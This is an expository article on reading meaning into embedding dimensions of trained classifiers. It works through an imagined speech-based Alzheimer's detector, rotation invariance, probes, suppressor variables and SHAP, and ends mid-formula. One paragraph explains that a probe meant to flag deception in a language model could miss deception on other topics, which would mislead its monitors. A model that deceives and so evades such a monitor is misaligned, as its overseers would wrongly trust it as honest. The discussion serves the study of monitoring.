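# Interpreting the embedding dimensions of a trained classifier: what such readings can and cannot show

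## How an embedding becomes a verdict, and what is claimed about it afterwards

An embedding is the list of numbers a trained neural network uses to represent an input, such as a recording, an image or a passage of text. The list usually has several hundred or a few thousand positions, called dimensions, and inputs that are alike in ways the network has learned to detect get similar lists. The values result from training, and no engineer decides in advance what a dimension should stand for.

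Embeddings are often used to build detectors, which are classifiers that predict whether an input has some property. A small classifier trained on embeddings from a large pretrained network can work well with few labelled examples. Researchers have built such detectors for illness in a voice, generated images, AI-written text and dishonest answers from language models. Because the classifier is small, its developers can look up which embedding dimensions weigh most in its verdicts. They may then be tempted to work out what those dimensions stand for and report that as the reason for the verdict.

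### From a recording to a score

An imagined detector of Alzheimer's disease, built from parts that real detectors use, will serve as an example. Its pretrained network is the large version of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that learns mostly from unlabelled audio. The network outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each time step of about 0.02 seconds, so one minute of speech produces some 3,000 vectors. *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (2025), a study of Alzheimer's detection, took these vectors from the eighth of the network's 24 layers because earlier work had found more acoustic and phonetic information in the middle layers. The vectors can be averaged into a single embedding, as *Classifying Dementia in the Presence of Depression* (2023) did with a smaller version of the network that outputs 768 numbers per time step. The imagined detector also averages them, which gives one vector, h, with 1,024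 dimensions.

On top of h sits a linear head, the only part that learns anything about the illness. It holds one weight for each dimension and a constant, b, and computes a score:

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b

The verdict is "ill" if the score is above a threshold and "healthy" if it is below. A lower threshold catches more people who are ill but also labels more healthy people as ill, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

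Developers fit the weights to training data, here recordings whose diagnoses they know. Logistic regression, a standard method, converts the score s into a probability of illness, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the weights and constant that make the known diagnoses most probable. In this formula, raising dimension i by one unit while holding every other dimension fixed multiplies the odds of illness by e^(wᵢ), where wᵢ is that dimension's weight.

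With 1,024 weights and perhaps 200 recordings, a head can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so success on the training data means little. Developers therefore test on recordings held out of training. They usually summarize the results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score controls above patients.

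A high AUROC can rest on very few people. In *Unified Multi-task Learning for Voice-Based Detection of Diverse Clinical Conditions*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one system to screen for nine conditions. They kept all of a patient's recordings on the same side of the split, so the system could not score well by recognizing a voice. Its AUROC for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment was 0.97 ± 0.01. The test set held 786 recordings, but they came from only six patients and six controls. If each person counted once, there would be 36 patient-control pairs, and ranking a single pair in the wrong order would lower the AUROC by almost 0.03. The ±0.01 reflects variation across five training runs, not how much the result would vary with different patients. The controls also had other disorders, so the AUROC does not measure how well the system tells patients from healthy people.

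Even a reliable AUROC only measures how well the scores separate two groups in data from the same source. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms. This is why researchers want to examine a model's internals.

### "It detects the illness by hearing hesitant speech"

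Suppose the imagined detector scores 0.90 on held-out speakers, and its developers want to know why. They sort the weights and find that dimension 417 has the largest. Across the recordings, that dimension's value correlates at 0.6 with the share of time the speaker is silent. They play the twenty recordings with the highest values and hear people searching for words. So they write that the detector detects the illness from hesitant speech.

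The label "hesitant" sounds right partly because it fits earlier medical findings. A scoping review, *The order in speech disorder* (2025), found that successful classifiers for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment concentrated on speech rate and pauses. But "hesitant" covers several measurements, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. *Acoustic Speech Analysis in Alzheimer's Disease* (Saeedi, Hetjens and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies with 386 patients and 614 healthy controls. Patients spoke more slowly, in shorter stretches, with more breaks in the voice. Their pauses were on average 0.30 seconds longer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.71, which includes no difference. Part of the problem is that studies disagree on how long a silence must last to count as a pause. An analyst who says "hesitant" can be right about one measurement and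 wrong about another, which makes the claim hard to refute.

Published work also infers a model's reasons from correlations. Nguyen, Fredouille and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?*, studied a wav2vec 2.0 model that scores how intelligible patients are after cancer of the mouth or throat. They correlated its embeddings with 25 standard acoustic measures and found average correlations of 0.77 for spectral measures, 0.71 for prosodic measures (pitch and loudness), and 0.65 for voice quality. They concluded that the model "relies more on" the spectral and prosodic information. But they analysed only the pretrained network, not the layers that turn embeddings into a score. A network never trained on intelligibility ratings might well show similar correlations.

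Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, went further by rewriting the embeddings of a Parkinson's disease detector as 64 features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each embedding with only a few active features. One feature correlated at 0.85 with spectral flux, which measures how quickly the sound changes from moment to moment, and the correlation with the detector's prediction was −0.94. They concluded that the model "bases its predictions on" flux and a related measure. A correlation with the prediction is better evidence than a correlation with the embedding alone, but it is still only a correlation. They also weighted the flux by the detector's own attention scores, so the measure depends partly on the detector it is meant to explain. And a classifier given the same acoustic measures as input reaches an F1 score (a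 combined measure of misses and false alarms) of only about 66, against 81 for the detector under study. Plantinga and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the detector may find better stretches of audio to measure, or may use language.

### Six premises

The sentence about hesitant speech needs all of the following to be true.

1. Dimension 417 is a stable object, one that would turn up again if the developers retrained the detector, and the right unit to interpret.
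2. Its large weight shows how it bears on the verdict.
3. Its match with silence is not chance.
4. It carries hesitation, and not something that merely accompanies hesitation in these recordings.
5. The detector uses hesitation.
6. Hesitation belongs to the illness, and not to the way the developers gathered the data.

An analyst who was 90% sure of each of six premises, and had independent grounds for each, could be only 53% sure of the conclusion. Real premises are not independent, so this figure only illustrates how doubt can accumulate over a long argument.

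Choosing a single dimension as the unit of explanation is an assumption, and it is easy to overlook because the software prints results by dimension. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, since information that seems to be in one unit may be spread over many. The most common alternative to a single dimension is a direction, which is a weighted combination of dimensions.

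When a search covers many pairs, chance becomes a plausible explanation for a strong match. Piao and colleagues compared 128 embedding dimensions with 131 acoustic measures, or 16,768 possible pairs, and reported the best-matching dimension for each measure. The strongest match they describe, 0.81, was for laryngeal cancer, where the test set contained recordings from four people.

A dimension can match a concept by more than chance and still be given the wrong label. Lee and colleagues give a toy example in which every doctor in the training data is male, every male is a doctor, and a neuron responds to them. Only new examples, such as female doctors or men who are not doctors, can show whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". The same problem arises with hesitation, which can coincide with old age, quiet speech and an unfamiliar task, among other things.

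The premise about weight can be true when the premise about use is false. Suppose only two dimensions change when a speaker hesitates more. Dimension 417, which has a weight of 2, rises by 1, and dimension 88, which has a weight of 1, falls by 2. Their contributions change by +2 and −2, so the score stays the same. Dimension 417 matters to the verdict and responds to hesitation, yet hesitation makes no difference to the verdict. A weight gives the effect of changing one dimension while all the others stay fixed, and a change in someone's speech does not keep the others fixed.

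The last premise concerns the world outside the detector. In some datasets of patients' speech, the silences alone reveal the diagnosis because of how the recordings were made. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the model's subject matter, which must be confirmed with evidence from outside the model.

### Encoded and used

Much of the argument depends on what "encoded" and "used" mean. A concept, such as loudness or truth, is a property that people can name and label without looking at the embedding. It is encoded if one can predict it from the embedding. The standard test is a probe, a simple model trained to make that prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a linear form of the probe, which has the same structure as the detector's head. Both multiply the embedding by weights and add a constant. A concept is used if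 changing only that concept changes the detector's output.

A linear head's score depends on the embedding h only through w·h, so moving h in any direction at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, there are 1,023 independent directions of this kind. A probe could therefore find a speaker's sex, accent and microphone in the embedding even if none of them affected the verdict.

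Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode from a network and what the network used. They trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. The model divides each image into patches and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the total count from the vectors of patches that contained a shape. They also copied these vectors from an image with two shapes into the model's processing of an image with one, to see whether its answer would change. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate but copying the vectors had no effect, so the count was encoded there but not used. In the middle layers, copying a vector changed the answer from one to two even though the probes did badly. A weak probe result therefore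 does not prove that part of a network is unused. This experiment on one small model and an artificial task is enough to show that neither decodability nor causal effect implies the other, but it does not show how often they diverge in working detectors.

Testing for use means changing one property and nothing else, which is harder with speech than with black squares. One could make a recording more hesitant by splicing in pauses, but this also makes it longer, and the pauses have to contain something, either pure digital silence or the hum of a room.

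### Two meanings of "spurious"

Critics call both detectors and their explanations spurious, but not always in the same sense. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains that in statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two quantities. Machine-learning researchers mostly ask instead whether the correlation is relevant to the task, holds up on new data, resembles what a human would use, or does harm. Bell and Wang's example is a pneumonia detector that responded to the metal token technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays. The token's position varied by hospital.

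A confound is a property that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of the phenomenon the detector is meant to detect. (Some authors reserve "confounder" for a common cause; *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends "shortcut" for the feature that a model exploits.) A spurious signal is a confound that the detector uses. A spurious interpretation is an analyst's false statement about what a dimension, direction or detector responds to. Analysts can misinterpret even a good detector. They can also find meaning where there is none, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents that standard methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

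The imagined detector could sit in any of four positions, and its AUROC of 0.90 would be compatible with each:

| | The signal is genuine | The signal is a confound |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is true | The detector uses hesitation, and the analyst says so. | The detector uses the hiss of the clinic's microphone, and the analyst says so. |
| The reading is false | The detector uses slow articulation. The analyst says "hesitation". | The detector uses the hiss, which is easiest to measure in pauses. The analyst says "hesitation". |

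The remedies also differ. A confound requires better recordings, while a false reading requires a better analysis, and the detector may not need to change. The bottom right corner is the worst case because the explanation hides the fault it should have exposed.

### Who acts on such readings

In medicine, researchers offer these readings as reasons to trust a model. Plantinga and colleagues hope that analyses like theirs will build trust with clinicians, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the agreement between their correlations and the known effects of treatment reinforces the model's clinical trustworthiness. In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), two primary care physicians reviewed explanations of a speech-based detector of cognitive impairment for 70 samples, without seeing the diagnosis or the model's verdict, which guards against one bias. But a physician can judge only whether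 an explanation makes clinical sense, and "hesitant speech" would make clinical sense even in the bottom right corner of the table. The samples also came only from cases that the model had classified correctly, so the review could not show how convincing the explanations of its mistakes would be.

In education, a student whose essay a detector flags as AI-written may receive the reading as the reason for the flag. The student can try to answer that reason, but if it is false, the answer does not address what produced the flag.

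Developers of AI systems have begun to rely on probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a diagnostic technique became a working safety monitor for Google's language model. The technique is attractive because it reuses numbers that the model already computes. Some of these probes are meant to flag deceptive intent. If a probe labelled "deception" actually tracks the topic of the conversation, it will raise no alarm when a model deceives on some other topic, and the people monitoring it may wrongly conclude that the model is honest.

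## Whether a single dimension has a meaning of its own

The claim that a detector hears hesitation begins with dimension 417, as if that dimension were a natural part of the detector. A short piece of algebra gives a reason to doubt this. Take any rotation Q, apply it to every embedding h and also to the detector's weights w, and the scores do not change:

(Qw)·(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = w·h

The last step works because Qᵀ, the transpose of the rotation Q, undoes it. There are infinitely many rotations, so one can write the same detector in infinitely many coordinate systems. The detector gives every recording the same score in all of them, but the numbers at position 417 differ between systems.

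### A loudness detector in two coordinate systems

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, loudness and pitch, which vary independently and by the same amount. A detector that uses only loudness has the weights (1, 0). A recording with loudness 3 and pitch 1 has the embedding (3, 1) and gets a score of 3.

Rotating the weights and the embedding by 45 degrees gives weights of (0.71, 0.71) and an embedding of (1.41, 2.83). The score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83, which is still 3 apart from rounding.

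An analyst who sees only the rotated version finds two equally important dimensions, 0.71 × (loudness − pitch) and 0.71 × (loudness + pitch). Each correlates with pitch as strongly as with loudness, so the analyst will probably report that the detector relies on both. But pitch cancels out in the score, just as hesitation did in the example with dimensions 417 and 88. Neither dimension means "loudness" any more, although the direction given by the two weights together still does.

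### How the fitting method affects the list of important dimensions

Developers who fitted their detector in the rotated coordinates might or might not get the same one, depending on the method. To keep so many weights from fitting chance patterns, they usually add a penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty, as in ridge regression, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Rotation does not change that sum, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so an L2-penalised fit finds the same detector in both systems. The list of its most important dimensions still changes completely, so reproducing the detector is no evidence that the list can be reproduced.

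An L1 penalty uses the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it. Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that only the L2 version of this family of penalties ignores rotation. Analysts like L1 because it sets small weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of nonzero weights. After a rotation of 20 degrees, the loudness detector has the weights (0.94, 0.34), and a strong enough L1 penalty will remove the second. The detector is then proportional to 0.94 × loudness − 0.34 × pitch, so the choice of coordinates has made it respond to pitch when it should not.

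The effect of scaling each dimension separately, a routine step before fitting, also depends on the axes. Suppose pitch varies ten times as much as loudness. Dividing each original dimension by its own spread gives the two equal spread. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both dimensions already have the same spread, so the division leaves pitch as dominant as before. An L2-penalised fit will then give different detectors in the two coordinate systems.

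Decision trees split the data on one dimension at a time. A rule such as "loudness above 2" takes one split in the original coordinates, but a staircase of many splits once the coordinates are rotated. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, on embeddings of microscope images to tell whether cells had a particular genetic change. In one condition they rotated the embeddings at random before training, which destroys no information. The AUROC fell for five of the six genes, for example from 0.693 to 0.668, and barely changed for the sixth. For all six genes, the trees spread their splits more evenly over the dimensions, so any ranking of those dimensions also became flatter.

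### What comes back after retraining

Whether this matters in practice depends on what the developers retrain. If they keep the released copy of wav2vec 2.0 and refit only the linear head, dimension 417 remains the same quantity, so statements about it at least refer to something fixed. But if someone retrains the speech network from a new random start, it may have no dimension like the old 417.

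In transformers, the architecture behind wav2vec 2.0 and most language models, each layer reads from a vector called the residual stream and adds its result back. *ARO* (2026) explains that, with a common form of normalisation, rotating together all the weight matrices that read from or write to this stream leaves the network's function exactly unchanged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two idealized networks of this kind can match perfectly as wholes even when no residual dimension of one matches any dimension of the other.

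Something close to this seems to happen in practice. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, that differed in their random seeds. A rotation largely aligned the copies' embeddings, and it looked like a random one. Its distance from no rotation was 31.99, and a random rotation's would be about 32.00. If the copies had learned the same dimensions in a different order, reordering them would have removed this distance. The best reordering reduced it only to 29.6, about what it would achieve on a random rotation. This corresponds to an average coefficient of roughly 0.14 between a dimension and the one it was paired with in the other copy, where 1 would be a perfect match.

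Retraining a classifier can change which labels are neighbours in its embedding space, as well as rotate the embeddings. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), ten image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings always placed certain labels next to each other, but other labels changed neighbours from seed to seed. For example, "frog" sat between a given pair of labels in only some runs.

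Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that people can confuse when they call a representation stable. A representation has *statistical identifiability* if retraining gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, such as a rotation. It has *structural identifiability* if it also matches real factors behind the data, up to a simple transformation. A network could learn the same mixture of hesitation and microphone hiss in every run, making its representation statistically but not structurally identifiable.

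Nelson and colleagues' main theorem concerns statistical identifiability. Informally, if training always leads to the same outputs, then the embeddings inside the network are nearly the same each time, up to rotation, reflection and a shift. The more the later layers stretch or squeeze distances, the more the embeddings can differ while still leading to the same outputs. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test.

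### Using independence to choose the axes

To remove the remaining freedom to rotate, Nelson and colleagues use a statistical method called independent components analysis (ICA). It first whitens the embeddings, transforming them so that all dimensions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Whitened data stay whitened under every rotation, so correlations can't determine which rotation to choose. ICA chooses one using the fact that a mixture of independent quantities usually looks more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. It rotates the axes until the values along them look as little like bell curves as possible.

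In the two-dimensional example, this would recover loudness and pitch from the rotated dimensions. Only their order and signs (whether "louder" is positive or negative, for example) would remain undetermined, and neither matters much for interpretation.

But ICA can recover loudness and pitch only under certain conditions. If both followed bell curves exactly, every rotation would fit the data equally well, and ICA could not choose among them. If they depended on each other, as they do when people raise their voices, ICA could find a different pair of axes. Nelson and colleagues' theorem on structural identifiability therefore assumes that the real factors are independent and not bell-shaped, that the process turning them into data roughly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. Clinical speech is unlikely to meet the independence assumption, since hesitation,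 slow articulation and age tend to occur together.

On real models, ICA helps only partly. Nelson and colleagues aligned the embeddings of separately trained models in different ways and measured the remaining distance between them as a fraction of the embedding space's width. For two copies of Pythia-160M, this error was 0.219 after matching dimensions one to one and 0.150 after the best rotation. Applying ICA to each copy separately gave 0.202, which closes a quarter of the gap between those two errors. ICA closed 40% of the gap for an image classifier and 59% in the best case, a pair of masked autoencoders (networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of their input).

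They also tested whether the ICA axes match real factors, using image collections with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. One of their scores measures how far each dimension tracks a single factor. ICA raised this score from 0.34 to 0.79 on simple computer-generated shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a real robot. They used the known factors to choose the training settings, which an analyst of patients' speech could not do.

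### Comparing directions by their angle

A natural response is to interpret directions instead of dimensions, because directions rotate along with the embedding. Analysts often compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Rotation preserves cosine similarity, but some other transformations change it without affecting the model's behaviour.

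Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, study classifiers that learn one vector per label. Imagine a speech detector with the labels "Alzheimer's", "depression" and "healthy". Its developers notice that the first two label vectors have a cosine of 0.8 and conclude that the detector treats the two illnesses as similar. If the detector uses softmax, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities that sum to 1, this does not follow. Softmax gives label y the probability

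p(y) = e^(h·g(y)) / Σ e^(h·g(y′))

where g(y) is the vector for label y and the sum runs over all labels. Adding the same vector v to every label vector multiplies the top and the bottom by e^(h·v), which cancels.

Adding the same vector to every label vector can change the cosine similarity between two of them. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example with the label vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to every label vector changes these two to (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which have a cosine of −1. A different shift makes the cosine 1. The classifier's probabilities are the same in all three cases.

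Centring the label vectors to sum to zero gives each cosine a unique value but does not make it informative about probabilities. Nielsen gives a centred example in which two labels with a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for first place, because a third label scores higher whenever their scores are equal. One can instead use the differences between label vectors, which do not change when the same vector is added to every label vector. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all such differences determine which rankings of the labels the model can produce. For sigmoid classifiers, which decide on each label separately, the ordinary cosines determine which combinations of labels are possible. A detector with a single weight vector, like the imagined one for Alzheimer's disease, avoids the problem of shifts because its weights are already a difference between "ill" and "healthy".

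These theorems do not cover cosines between the embeddings of inputs, which have problems too. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) showed that the training objectives of common word embeddings determine them only up to any invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others, which changes cosines. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) makes the same argument for hidden layers. A given cosine also means different things in different networks. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), six networks ranked sentence pairs by similarity about equally well, but 17.5% of the pairs reached a cosine of 0.8 in one network and 84.5% in another.

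### Why some axes may matter after all

The rotation argument depends on all coordinate systems being equivalent, which is not quite true in real networks because many contain functions that act on one coordinate at a time. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If (3, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (2.83, 1.41). ReLU leaves this unchanged because neither value is negative, so rotating back gives (3, −1) rather than (3, 0). There is therefore a stronger case for treating individual neurons as natural units when such a function is applied to them.

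Most detectors built on transformers read the residual stream, and no elementwise activation function acts on it directly. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) mentions two other things that could make its axes special: the separate multiplier that normalisation applies to each dimension, and Adam, the most common training algorithm. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients, so its path depends on the axes, whereas plain gradient descent treats rotated copies of a model alike. Singh trained transformers that began as the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention components. They stayed together under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56%. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam.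 So training can single out particular axes, but this gives no reason to expect that they line up with anything a person could name.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct test. It follows a design from *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which contrasted the "convergent basis" hypothesis, that separately trained networks arrive at similar individual dimensions, with the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis, that they share only the overall geometry. De Varda and colleagues matched each dimension of one language model with the most similar dimension of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. They then randomly rotated the first model's embeddings and repeated the matching. If the original dimensions were arbitrary, the rotation should not change the correlations.

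The average correlation was 0.27 with the original dimensions and 0.25 after rotation. The difference is tiny, but the correlation was higher with the original dimensions in all 12 pairs of models. The best possible rotation gave a far higher correlation than either. Even for two copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed, the correlation was 0.30, so a dimension's best counterpart accounted for about 9% of its variation. Such a slight preference for the original dimensions is compatible with McCann's result, since it would hardly show in a distance computed over the whole rotation.

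The original dimensions also matched linguistic properties a little better than rotated ones did. These properties included grammatical correctness and ratings of how strongly a word evokes each of the senses. More relevantly for detectors, when de Varda and colleagues predicted these properties with ridge regression, the weights were concentrated on fewer dimensions than in any of the random rotations they tried. Ridge regression would find the same predictor in every rotation, so the concentration comes from the network's own axes. A list of top dimensions is therefore not entirely arbitrary, at least for the model that produced it.

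Single dimensions may be easier to interpret in image detectors. De Varda and colleagues report that earlier work on convolutional networks, a common design for images, found the original axes much closer to the best possible ones. It is unclear whether this applies to wav2vec 2.0, which processes sound with a convolutional front end followed by a transformer.

### Single dimensions that carry a lot

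Some dimensions stand out within one model. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, studied dimensions whose variance is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight language models on five yes-or-no tasks. They then classified each sentence using only the highest-variance dimension, by whether its value was above a threshold. Relative to the full model, this lowered accuracy by about 3% on average for GPT-2, 16% for BERT and 19% for RoBERTa. On a task of judging sentiment, GPT-2 scored 91.7% with the single dimension and 91.8% with the full model.

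In the fine-tuned GPT-2, a single dimension is nearly enough to make the decision. The same few dimensions stood out whatever the task, but the information they carried depended on the fine-tuning, so a label such as "sentiment" would fit one fine-tuned copy and not the next. Rudman and colleagues also found the same outliers across random seeds, but every seed started from the same pretrained network. Showing that outliers are not specific to that network would require repeating the pretraining and finding dimensions, at whatever positions, that again suffice for the same tasks.

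Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, tried to give single dimensions linguistic labels. They had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of several properties. A pair for negation might be "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They gave each of BERT's 768 dimensions an importance score for each property, made up of three parts:

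- 60% for how consistently the dimension shifts between the two sentences, according to a Wilcoxon signed-rank test,
- 20% for its mutual information with the property, a measure of how much the dimension's value reveals about which sentence it came from,
- 20% for its weight in a logistic regression that keeps only the most useful dimensions.

Each part was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Dimension 544 scored 0.9987 for negation, while the best score in a control set of unrelated sentences was 0.37.

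That contrast is weaker than it looks. If the rescaling was done within each property, as seems likely from the numbers, a score near 1 means only that a dimension ranked first on all three parts of the score, not that it encodes negation almost perfectly. In the control set, every dimension got the same result on the Wilcoxon test, so the test could not distinguish between them, and the highest possible score was probably 0.4.

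The classification results are more convincing. For most properties, a classifier needed fewer than 12 of the top-scoring dimensions to reach 95% of the accuracy it had with all 768. For definiteness ("the bird" against "a bird"), the 100 lowest-scoring dimensions gave 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. So in this copy of BERT, the information is spread unevenly over the dimensions.

These results do not show that each dimension has one meaning. The 25 dimensions that best identified intensifiers (words like "surprisingly") also separated definite from indefinite sentences with 84% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for the full embedding. Karwa and Singh examined one trained copy of each model and did not switch dimensions off to test whether BERT relies on them. For the negation result to hold in a retrained BERT, some dimension would have to separate new negated sentences about as well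 as dimension 544 does, and better than the best of the 768 dimensions in a randomly rotated copy. That dimension could be at any position, since the order of dimensions is arbitrary.

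## What a weight or importance score says about a dimension

The developers of the imagined Alzheimer's detector chose dimension 417 for its large weight, but raw weights are hard to compare because dimensions differ in spread. A weight of 2 on a dimension that varies by 0.1 moves the score less than a weight of 0.5 on a dimension that varies by 1. Analysts can correct for this by multiplying each weight by its dimension's standard deviation. This doesn't solve the harder problem that a detector can need a dimension that contains no information about the illness.

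### A useful dimension with no signal in it

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two channels of a brain recording. The same algebra applies to two embedding dimensions:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal, which differs between patients and controls, and d is an unrelated disturbance, such as room noise. The weights (1, −1) give the score x₁ − x₂ = s + d − d = s, so the detector recovers the signal exactly. The two weights are equally large, but x₂ contains none of the signal, so a detector that had only x₂ would do no better than chance.

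Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. It doesn't predict the outcome by itself, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Suppose s has a variance of 1 and d has a variance of 9. Then x₁ alone has a correlation of 0.32 with s, and subtracting x₂ from x₁ raises the correlation to 1.

A suppressor can have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. In the best linear classifier, the second channel has twice the weight of the first. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

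Dimension 417 could also be a suppressor. Suppose dimension 12 tracks how much a speaker's loudness varies, which changes with both the illness and the share of silence. If patients and controls are silent equally often, the detector can use dimension 417 to remove the effect of silence from dimension 12. The developers would find that dimension 417 has a large weight and tracks silence. But "hesitant speech" would still be the wrong explanation, because the effect of extra silence would cancel out, as in the example with dimensions 417 and 88.

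### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, meaning a recipe for extracting a quantity from the data. They contrast it with a pattern, which describes how strongly that quantity shows up in each channel. For a detector with a single score, the pattern is

a = Cov(x)w / Var(w·x)

where Cov(x) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the dimensions. Multiplying it by w gives each dimension's covariance with the score.

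In the example with x₁ and x₂, let s have variance 1 and d have variance v. The first row of Cov(x) is then (1 + v, v) and the second is (v, v). Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives

Cov(x)w = (1 + v − v, v − v) = (1, 0)

The score is s, which has variance 1, so the division changes nothing. In the pattern, the signal is entirely in x₁, however strong the disturbance is.

The formula assumes a linear model and centred data (each dimension has its mean subtracted). The extracted quantities must be uncorrelated with whatever the pattern leaves unexplained in the data, and if there are several, they must be linearly independent. Haufe and colleagues prove that under these conditions only one pattern fits a given filter. They also warn that if the score still contains noise, the channels that carry this noise will appear in the pattern.

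The filter and the pattern point in the same direction when the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of embeddings. A rough check is whether dimension 417 differs on average between patients and controls. If it doesn't, a linear detector is probably using it to correct other dimensions.

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a weak signal overlapped with a much stronger disturbance. The weights correlated with the true pattern of the signal at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised all three correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The weights were also consistently large in a group of channels that carried the disturbance but no signal, so neither a significance test nor a replication would have exposed the mistake of reading those weights as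 signal.

The short lists of dimensions that an L1 penalty produces are no safer to interpret. A filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many dimensions, so the length of the list does not show how many carry it.

### Different weights with nearly the same accuracy

Correlated dimensions also make the weights themselves arbitrary to some degree. Suppose two dimensions are both copies of the signal, each with a little independent noise of variance 0.01. Three quite different pairs of weights do almost equally well:

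| Weights | Correlation of the score with the signal | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.998 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| (1, 0) | 0.995 | (1.00, 0.99) |
| (2, −1) | 0.976 | (0.97, 0.94) |

Depending on the weights, an analyst would conclude that the second dimension matters as much as the first, doesn't matter, or counts against the illness. The patterns are nearly identical and show the signal in both dimensions.

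With 1,024 dimensions and 200 recordings, the weights can move in at least 824 independent directions without changing the score of any training recording. Many sets of weights therefore fit the training data equally well, and the penalty determines which one is selected. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* how the Lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, while the Elastic Net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, spreads the weight over the group. Two teams using different penalties on the same recordings could therefore publish different lists of important dimensions for detectors that work equally well.

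New data can also change the list. Haufe and colleagues report that they often get considerably different filters from recordings of the same person in the same session, while the patterns stay relatively stable.

### What SHAP adds to the weights

Many analysts replace weights with SHAP values, including in speech research, where one study ranks the embedding dimensions of an emotion recogniser this way. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For one recording, the calculation goes as follows:

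1. Start with the detector's average score, which is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the recording.
2. Reveal the recording's dimensions one at a time, in some order, and update the expected score after each.
3. Note how much the expected score changes when dimension i is revealed.
4. Repeat this for every possible order and average the changes.

As a formula, with M dimensions,

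φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

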